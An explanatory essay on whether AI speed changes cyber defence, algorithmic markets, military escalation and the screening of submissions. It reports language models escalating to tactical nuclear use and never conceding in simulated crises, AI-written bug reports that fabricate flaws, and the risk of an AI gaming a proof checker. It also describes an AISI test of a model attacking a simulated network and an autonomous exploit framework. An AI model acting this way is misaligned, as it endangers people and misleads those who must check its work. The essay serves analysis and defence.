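The Morris worm infected 10% of the internet in less than a day in 1988. In 2003, the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would take between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to process an article-length set of security data. In the first 20 seconds, the number of machines infected with Slammer would have grown fivefold.

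Intruders who work by hand are also getting faster. According to the security company CrowdStrike, after breaking into a first machine in 2025, they took an average of 29 minutes to reach another machine or gain higher privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds. But the average had been falling since 2021, before most people had access to a language model, and Hutchins finds little evidence that AI explains the more recent decline.

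Many companies sell AI that assesses security alarms faster than human analysts can. Hutchins thinks faster assessment addresses only part of the delay. Suppose AI recognises a break-in instantly, but managers need 30 minutes to agree on a response and carry it out. The average intruder will already have moved on. The company would gain more by deciding in advance what to do.

Hutchins recommends defences that don't depend on a decision. Companies can store passwords where an intruder can't reach them, give every machine a different administrator password and block connections between machines that have no reason to communicate. They can also disconnect a machine from the network automatically when a reliable alarm goes off. Automatic disconnection works at machine speed but only follows a fixed rule, and most security software already includes it. A false alarm may interrupt an employee's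 work for a few minutes, but the company may lose its whole network if it misses a real attack.

If Hutchins is right, the bank in the contest model has several cheap alternatives to AI, so its 1% chance of winning without AI no longer applies.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts these recommendations but accuses Hutchins of using data selectively. Hutchins relies on CrowdStrike's breakout times while dismissing its claim that attacks by AI-enabled attackers rose by 89%, although both come from the same company's monitoring. The criticism is partly fair, since CrowdStrike's customers may be unrepresentative in both cases. But computers record the time of each action, whereas an attacker's use of AI is usually something that an analyst has to infer. It is reasonable to trust the times more.

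### Attackers who adapt

The best reply to Hutchins is that an AI attacker, unlike a worm such as Slammer, can try something else when a defence blocks it. Slammer did the same thing on every machine, so a defence that stopped it once would stop it everywhere.

*Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) discusses an Anthropic threat report and notes that attackers now rebuild their malware as fast as defenders detect it, while a government security team may need weeks to get a new detection rule approved. If each rebuild takes three hours and approval takes two weeks, attackers can rebuild their malware 112 times before the new rule takes effect. An AI that wrote the rule in a minute would hardly change that, because approval takes up nearly all the time. The government could instead let its security team introduce rules immediately and review them afterwards.

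Attackers are also leaving less time to patch. When the WannaCry worm appeared, Microsoft's patch for the flaw it used had been available for about two months. In February 2026, CISA issued an alert about a serious flaw that an AI research agent had discovered in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which someone had published a working demonstration began within 48 hours of its publication.

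The growing number of software flaws is another problem for Hutchins's advice to "do the basics", because one of the basics is installing updates, which takes more work as flaws multiply. The other defences are much less affected. A company that has separated its payroll computers from its public website doesn't have to separate them again whenever someone finds a new flaw. The increase in flaws is therefore a reason to rely more on such defences and less on patches.

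Hutchins's claim that attackers have barely adopted AI is less convincing now. It was already debatable in September, because Google Threat Intelligence Group had announced in May that it had found an attack on a previously unknown flaw, the first it believed criminals had developed with AI. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google and Mandiant described an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Google has a commercial interest here, since it sells both AI and security services, but a detailed report of an actual attack tool is better evidence than a general claim about speed.

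Hutchins therefore seems to have underestimated how soon attackers would use AI. But the framework exploited flaws that already had patches, so organisations that had installed them would have been safe from those attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, had told organisations in May to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", as Hendrix and Faler report.

### What tests of AI show

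The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview as an attacker on a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Hutchins estimates that each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success.

Hutchins treats the seven failures as evidence against the more alarming claims, because the network was deliberately vulnerable, with no security software and nobody defending it. That conclusion was reasonable for the model AISI tested, but it may not hold for long. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, and developers have released stronger models since. Also, $42,000 would not deter a gang that expected a ransom of $1 million.

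AISI advised defenders to install updates regularly, control who has access to what, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, but did not recommend any AI product.

There is much less evidence about AI as a defender during an attack. Hutchins looked for reliable comparisons of how fast AI and human attackers work and found only marketing articles that didn't explain their methods. Without such comparisons, nobody can say how often an AI defender would stop an AI attacker in time.

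Researchers could test this by setting up four copies of the same network: one with only default settings, one with Hutchins's defences, one with an AI defender and one with both. They would then run the same AI attacker against each network a few hundred times and count the successful attacks, false alarms and hours of lost work. The most useful comparison would be between the network with Hutchins's defences and the one with both, because it would show what AI adds for a company that already has the basic defences.

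Few companies are deciding whether to use AI at all, because security teams have used machine learning to sort alarms for more than a decade, much as mail providers use it to filter spam. A large company may receive far more alarms than its analysts can read, and AI could well be the cheapest way to sort them. Hutchins would add that many companies cause this overload themselves by switching on every alarm they can.

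### Attack or defence?

Whether AI makes attacking or defending relatively easier (often called a question about the offence-defence balance) seems to vary by stage.

AI probably helps defenders more than attackers in finding flaws. Patrick Garrity, who analysed the data for VulnCheck, thinks AI models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the developers do. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day they were published has fallen, which fits that view. Defenders' gains also last, because a flaw is of no further use to attackers once everyone has installed the patch.

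VulnCheck also has an interest, because it sells data about which flaws attackers exploit. When Bressers says companies now have "a data problem", he is describing one that VulnCheck offers to solve. But its figures make the danger look smaller than most security companies do, so they are not exaggerated in the usual direction.

Attackers gain the advantage between a patch's announcement and its installation because they need only one unpatched machine, while a company has to find and update all of its own. Each extra flaw that AI discovers therefore helps defenders who patch quickly and endangers those who don't. A company that takes 43 days to install a patch would have been exposed for more than a month to all six groups attacking the BeyondTrust flaw.

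Once an intruder is inside a network, the balance is harder to judge. Hutchins argues that a defending AI has the harder job because it must interpret far more information, avoid false alarms, keep services running and stay within the law, while an attacking AI can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. But the intruder is in an unfamiliar network that the defender controls, and has to take many steps without setting off an alarm. If each of ten steps had a 10% chance of triggering automatic isolation, about 65% of intruders would be caught before they finished. At 20% per step, about 89% would be caught.

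Several people in the industry accept that good preparation can therefore matter more than fast reactions. Goldfarb (2026) argues in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals* that protecting software before a patch is available still depends mainly on several layers of defence. Steve Wallin of IBM, interviewed in Townsend (2026), *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, emphasises resilience and recovery. A company that can restore its systems from a clean backup has less to lose from an attack, however fast.

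The organisations in most danger are probably those that can't patch at all. Suppose a hospital has a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. If an AI finds a flaw in the scanner's software, nobody will write a patch, so an AI agent that installs patches will have nothing to install. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the rest of its network or replace it.

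## What happens when automated opponents act faster than people can respond?

The SQL Slammer worm spread at machine speed, meaning faster than a person can notice, decide and act. It didn't escalate, because it did the same thing to every computer it reached, whereas in escalation each side's move provokes a stronger one from the other. Loss of control means that the people responsible can no longer stop or redirect events in time to matter.

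Speed, escalation and loss of control can each occur without the others, though warnings about automated conflict often treat them as a single danger. A spam filter works at machine speed, but its owner can still switch it off. Two neighbours who keep building their fences higher are escalating, but slowly and on purpose. A landlord who has lost the password to a building's heating system has lost control of it, even though the system works slowly and the temperature is steady.

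### A $23 million book

In 2011, a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, and the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the sellers of the new copies were setting their prices by formula. Once a day, a seller called profnath changed its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook changed its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

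0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At nearly 27% a day, a $100 book passes $1,000 in 10 days and $23 million in 52.

Each formula had a plausible purpose. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook probably had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Prices rose because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. Since profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices climb.

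If both sellers had set their price at 0.9983 times the other's, each daily round would have multiplied the price by 0.9983², or about 0.9966, halving it roughly every 204 days. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a description of tools that keep a seller's price $1 below its rivals'. Two sellers using that rule would cut the price by $2 each round, so a $100 book would be free after 50 rounds unless one of them had set a minimum.

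The prices escalated slowly enough for people to respond, since each seller's changed only about once a day. Both sellers could have stepped in at any time, but neither was paying attention. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb much earlier. If bordeebook's price had been capped at $1,000, profnath's would have settled at $998.30.

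### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their findings:

- At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
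- High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold many of them on, and the price fell about 3%. As trading volume rose, the fund company's program sold faster.
- In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
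- At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

Under the 9% rule, the program's own sales could cause it to sell more. Suppose each contract it sold led other traders to exchange m contracts in the next minute. The program would then sell 0.09m more, so its sales would grow if m was above about 11. That is unlikely in a calm market, but much more likely when fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

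A person had chosen this rule. In an earlier sale, the same company had used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the records of every account in that futures market and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Their ordinary behaviour was enough to make an unusual situation worse. These traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The official account drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not fully independent.

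### Crashes that last less than a second

Much smaller crashes happen often. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden moves in individual stocks from 2006 to 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. Each move exceeded 0.8%, lasted less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten price changes in the same direction. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to recognise checkmate, and people rarely notice and react to anything in under a second.

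The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, the usual pattern for price movements, in which each doubling in size makes a move rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included shorter events. They concluded that below about a second, the market changes from a mix of people and machines to machines alone.

Their explanation is that traders crowd into the same strategies. In their model, traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, where m is the number of recent price movements a strategy takes into account. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. With 1,000 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, so about 62 traders share each one. Those traders buy or sell together, and the price jumps. With m = 10, there are 2,048 strategies, or about two for every trader, so crowding is rare.

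They published a version of this work in 2013, and it attracted wide attention. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson suggested that the same ideas could apply to cyberattacks and cyberwarfare.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that many of the events had a simpler cause, a single large order. They identified 5,529 mini flash crashes in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of these, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order moved it enough to meet the 0.8% threshold for a mini flash crash. A large order can move the price without any reaction from other programs, and a person could have placed it. But the timestamps were recorded only to the nearest second, a serious weakness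 in a study of events this short.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used much finer timestamps to study 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the biggest jumps often followed very little trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore attribute the events more to brief shortages of orders to trade against than to chains of machines reacting to one another.

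The later studies lacked complete order records, so they can't show how often fast programs caused the shortage by cancelling their orders. Still, they make Johnson and colleagues' explanation less convincing. Many price events are certainly too fast for people to respond to, but most probably involve little escalation.

### What trading pauses can do

During the five-second pause on 6 May, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices rose, so the pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to arrive. The timing is good evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though a single crash can't prove it.

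Nobody could have understood the crash in five seconds. The need to stop it arose faster than people could respond, but a fixed rule stopped it without AI.

Pauses by individual firms had the opposite effect. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risks. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no genuine buyers or sellers left. People's orders then went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

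In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any stock in the S&P 500 index whose price moves 10% within five minutes. The pause can limit a large crash, but most of the small ones don't trigger it. In Braun and colleagues' data, the average event moved the price by about 1.5%, and fewer than 2% moved it by more than 5%. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, about a dozen mini flash crashes a day were still occurring years later.

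Larger crashes have also continued. Braun and colleagues mention one in US shares in February 2018 and another in October 2016, when the pound lost almost 10% against the dollar. Currencies trade on many venues around the world, so no single exchange can halt all trading in them.

### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has also worked at the Pentagon, fears a military version of the flash crash. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, whereas battlefields have no such safeguard. Scharre raised the possibility of a "flash war" again in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The argument has four premises:

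1. Competition pushes armed forces to act faster, because each has to keep up with its rivals.
2. Events eventually move too fast for people to intervene.
3. Opposing systems then react to each other in ways that escalate the conflict, though neither side intended it.
4. Nobody has the power to halt both sides.

Opponents compete hardest on speed where the faster side wins the exchange, as in defence against an incoming missile. Faster decisions matter much less where the weapons are slow. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes over an hour to travel 1,000 km, so deciding to launch it ten seconds sooner gains very little.

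People are most likely to lose the chance to intervene where the speed of a fight depends on how quickly decisions are made, as in cyberattacks, combat with lasers and fighting at short range. Such fights could lead to a slower and much larger war. If an automated cyberattack accidentally spread into a rival's nuclear command network, officers there might think it was preparation for a first strike.

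Escalation is the least certain part of the argument. If two systems each answered every attack with 90% of that attack's strength, each round of two responses would reduce the violence to 81% of its previous level, however fast the systems acted. If each answered with 110%, the violence would grow by 21% per round, and at ten rounds a second it would double in less than half a second. Real weapons won't follow this simple formula, but speed makes escalation worse only if something else is already causing it.

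That cause could be hard to find in advance, because each side can test only its own system. Profnath's formula looked harmless, and no test of it alone would have revealed the spiral. Armed forces also have good reason to keep their formulas secret.

Scharre's comparison with markets supports the claim that people can lose the chance to intervene. It gives weaker support to the claim about escalation, because most very fast price events seem to have other causes. Speed is only one way AI could make war more likely. *Texas National Security Review*'s roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also lists miscalculation by machines, accidents and escalation that bypasses human checks.

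### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models handle escalation when there is plenty of time. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the declared intention, and the 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

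Every game included nuclear threats or posturing. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents. These accidents occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

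GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive under deadlines. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) in games with a deadline. Time pressure can therefore matter even when nothing happens at machine speed. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' storylines. The games also ended with a winner, which may have discouraged concessions, and no people played them for comparison.

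*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

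Payne's models used nuclear weapons more often partly because they had many more chances to, with games averaging almost 16 turns. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn, it would do so in about 27% of games, well short of the 64–86% that Payne observed. The rest of the difference is presumably because Payne's models faced an opponent and were trying to win, and because the studies used different models and options. A model's answer to a single question is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a long crisis.

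The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

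Their study has no human baseline either, and its fixed options leave out moves such as conditional talks. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The best comparison with people is probably by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which Payne describes. In a simulated crisis between the US and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts, though developers have replaced those models several times since.

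Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep their word, language models will matter mainly as advisers. When asked each escalation question five times, DeepSeek's model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42% of the questions. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency, and so would not know that the advice was unreliable.

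### AI-assisted targeting

A system that uses AI to propose targets can overwhelm the people checking them even when no opposing AI is forcing them to act quickly. Suppose it proposes 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds. If a team needed an hour to check each target properly, about 42 teams would have to work round the clock. Commanders can reduce this problem of volume by adding staff or striking fewer targets. If the target is a building, they usually have time to check what is inside because it doesn't move. A person who makes the final decision without that check is formally in control but may understand very little about the target.

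### Rivals without a shared authority

A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, under rules that traders know in advance, and can cancel some of the trades afterwards. Rival states have no shared authority that can halt all sides in this way, and the damage from a missile strike can't be undone.

A state could pause its own systems, but the separate pauses on 6 May show that a sensible precaution for one participant can make matters worse for all. In war, the opponent might also take advantage of the pause. But a country with nuclear submarines that its enemy can't find fits Hirshleifer's contest formula, in which a side that makes no effort can still win, better than it fits Tullock's. Its leaders can wait to learn whether a warning is real, without needing their rival's consent or a faster AI, because they could still retaliate afterwards.

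A state can also limit its own automatic responses, for example by requiring a person to approve anything stronger than the attack it has just suffered. Like a maximum price in bordeebook's program, such a limit can stop a spiral that neither side wants, even if only one side adopts it. It protects much less against an opponent who wants to win and knows where the limit is.

In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre asks what "rules of the road" for military AI the United States, Russia and China might accept. Limits on software would be hard to verify, because a state could change the code overnight. Rules about behaviour that the other side can observe, such as how close an uncrewed aircraft may fly to a border, would be easier to verify.

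## Which of these needs can be met without more AI?

Many of the needs described so far can be met with little or no AI. People can limit how much work comes in, make submitting it harder or more expensive, establish who or what made something, fix the weakness that creates the need, or check results with a fixed procedure. All of these methods have drawbacks, and most shut out some honest people. Improvements in AI make some of them ineffective but barely affect others.

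### curl and the flood of vulnerability reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. A small team maintains it, led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. From April 2019, anyone who reported a real vulnerability could earn a reward, or bounty. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments.

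In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025, as AI-written reports arrived in large numbers, the share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows a fabricated report that blamed a function that doesn't exist and included a debugging session for a crash that never happened.

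The curl team looked for ways to discourage false reports. In August 2025, Stenberg wrote on the curl mailing list that requiring a minimum reputation for reporters would be worth trying, but HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, had no such setting. Other people suggested a small fee per report. Stenberg rejected that because international payments and refunds create extra work, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. Instead, the project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

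Reports then fell sharply, but the project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg wasn't sure which change was responsible. Bounties can't fully explain the earlier rise in reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them and saw no similar rise.

The calm lasted about a month. In March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes more reports arriving after that, of much higher quality. By April they were arriving at just over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 11 April 2026. The team received seven that week and confirmed one. Most of the unconfirmed reports in this period described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, but it still takes time to establish that.

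Ending the bounty may well have driven away people who invented flaws for money, but it couldn't solve the new problem, because the new reports were often right about the code and the team couldn't safely ignore them. Each report takes Stenberg's team hours or days to assess, and the good ones take longest. According to figures Stenberg quotes from Contrast Security, a security company, an AI scan of another program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

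In July 2026 the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg writes that the maintainers recovered their energy and returned to work they had neglected, and that no emergency occurred. Nobody knows yet whether attackers gained anything from the pause. It didn't remove any flaws, and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them among curl's worst in years.

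Since late October, the team has asked people to report less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws before a fix reaches users.

The project also uses AI. Stenberg was trying out two AI reviewers in December 2025, according to the weekly e-mail of 13 December, and the project later adopted AI reviewers and code analysers. By May 2026, the analysers had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. People still have to judge what the analysers find. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

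Curl's maintainers use AI to find flaws before strangers do, but people who can tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless one are still scarce, and more AI scanning increases the demand for their time.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited its incoming work more directly. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have at most three in progress at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Submissions had almost doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

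Volunteers check the papers submitted to arXiv. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of the volunteers' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. The limit didn't stop growth in its first month.

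The limit may still have helped the volunteers. Suppose 39,000 people each submit one paper a month and another 100 each submit 20, for a total of 41,000. A limit of two removes 1,800 of the prolific group's papers. If the number of other authors also grows by 5%, the total still reaches a record of 41,150, but the volunteers have 1,800 fewer papers to check than they would without the limit. arXiv would need to publish how many papers used to come from people over the limit, and how long its volunteers now spend on checking, to show whether something like this happened.

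The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. A group of five could still submit ten papers a month. The limit most restricts productive researchers who work alone, including honest ones. AI can also weaken the limit by helping people who used to write no papers write two a month.

arXiv has raised the cost of submitting, too. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic e-mail address used to be enough. This shuts out some capable newcomers who have no contacts. Authors who submit unchecked AI output also risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, such as citations of papers that don't exist.

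In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, research-integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina supports the ban because it mainly targets paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. But the ban catches authors through their careless mistakes, and better AI makes fewer of them. A paper mill can also have a second AI check the references, which would create another need for AI.

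### Establishing who or what made something

A provenance record lets people check where a photo came from without judging whether it looks real. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others support, a camera calculates a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add signed records of later changes. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature with ordinary software, and the check fails if even one pixel has been changed without a record.

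AI detectors make more errors as fakes improve, but a better image generator doesn't make a camera's digital signature easier to forge. An attacker can instead try to get the camera to sign a fake, for example by photographing one on a high-quality screen. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image from a different camera. AI may well help attackers find more flaws of that kind.

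A missing record proves very little, because older cameras don't create one and many websites strip it out. If courts or newspapers required signed images, they would shut out witnesses with old phones. Some witnesses would also have good reason to remove a record that could identify them.

Supervised exams are more reliable because someone watches the student do the work. With one supervisor for every 30 students, a three-hour exam for 10,000 students takes about 1,000 hours of supervision. A panel of experienced readers would need more than three times as long to judge the same number of essays.

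But an exam can't test whether a student can carry out a six-month research project. It also disadvantages students who live far away or can't work well under time pressure, unless the university makes other arrangements. Students can cheat with hidden earpieces and camera glasses if the supervisor is careless, and cheating is even easier in remote exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body based in Britain, decided in 2025 to end most of its remote exams because of cheating with AI.

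Proof of personhood lets a website establish that an account belongs to a real person and, ideally, that nobody has more than one. An early attempt was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle in which users read distorted letters. CAPTCHAs relied on people being better at the puzzles than computers, but in 2023 Searles and colleagues reported that programs solved distorted text faster and more accurately than people did.

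World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, instead scans people's irises and gives each person one credential. AI has no iris to scan, but its operators can pay people for their credentials. If people rented them out for $20 a month, a spammer could have 1,000 accounts for $20,000 a month. That price would stop a lot of petty abuse but not a profitable fraud. The scan also excludes people who live far from a scanner or don't trust the project. In 2024, Spain's data-protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans there.

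A personhood credential doesn't show who wrote a text, since a real person can paste in an AI's essay. It is more useful for enforcing limits like arXiv's two papers per person, which someone could otherwise evade by opening 50 accounts.

### Removing the weakness

Programs in the C language can keep using memory after they have released it, or write beyond the space set aside for them, and attackers can exploit both mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust use fixed rules to prevent most of these mistakes. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects some unsafe code, and built-in checks stop the program if it tries to access memory outside the space set aside for it.

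The serious flaw that curl fixed in October was a mistake of this kind. Someone at Anthropic found it with an AI scanner, and a memory-safe language could probably have prevented it. But the maintainers don't intend to rewrite curl's 176,000 lines of C. They would have to learn a new language, they would introduce new bugs, and they would shut out users on the many systems that run curl but that Rust doesn't support.

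Google wrote new code for Android, its phone software, in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone, which took less work than rewriting it all. It reported in 2024 that the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% in five years. The approach works because new code contains a disproportionate share of the flaws.

AI can't exploit a memory error that doesn't exist, however capable it becomes. But it can look for other kinds of error, and programs written in memory-safe languages can still have plenty. The Log4j vulnerability of 2021, one of the most damaging ever, was in software written in Java, a memory-safe language.

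On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027. Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for it.

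In this case AI created an urgent need, but people can meet it by replacing the vulnerable algorithms with new ones, which are ordinary programs that run without AI. The switch is expensive. In 2024 the US government estimated that it would cost about $7.1 billion over a decade for its own systems, excluding national security. Signatures under one of the main new standards take up about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, which is a problem for small devices. Owners may also have to replace equipment that no longer gets updates.

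AI may eventually weaken the replacements too. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack found by an internal Claude model. The attack is on some problems from the same family as those the main post-quantum standards rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack doesn't break the standards but will probably improve. The group still recommended continuing the switch. Switching also can't protect messages sent under the old encryption that someone recorded and may decrypt later.

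### Fixed checks and proof checkers

The curl team struggled with vulnerability reports but had no comparable trouble with pull requests. About 200 automated checks build and test every proposed change, and nobody on the team has to look at one until it passes. Vulnerability reports have no such test, so a person has to read each one. Curl's problem was therefore partly that it had no easy way to screen reports, as well as the volume of AI-written material.

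Proof checkers such as Lean provide a much stricter check and are the hardest case to classify. The author writes a proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel can check a proof without being able to invent one, just as someone can check a finished sudoku without being able to solve it.

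AI can therefore write the proof while a program that uses no AI checks it. If an AI system makes 1,000 attempts and only the last is valid, the kernel rejects the first 999 and no mathematician has to read them. Without the kernel, large numbers of AI-written proofs would create a need for checking like the one in code review, and probably a worse one, since referees can take months to check a long proof.

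People still have to confirm that the AI has proved the right statement. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A mathematician who forgets this could state a theorem that is true in Lean but doesn't mean what they intended. Similarly, if a programmer asks only for proof that a sorting program always puts its output in order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

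Before AI could help, proofs about software took a huge amount of work. In 2009, researchers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, reported spending about 20 person-years on a proof covering some 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a proof for curl would take about 400 person-years. AI greatly reduces the work of writing such proofs, so in this case better AI makes a non-AI check more practical.

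The kernel could contain a bug, and an AI system that made enough attempts might find it. Users can reduce this risk by running a second, independently written checker. Lean can also print the assumptions behind a proof, and users should check them in case the AI added one that makes the theorem trivial. People who can't read Lean have to trust someone else to check that the formal statement is right.

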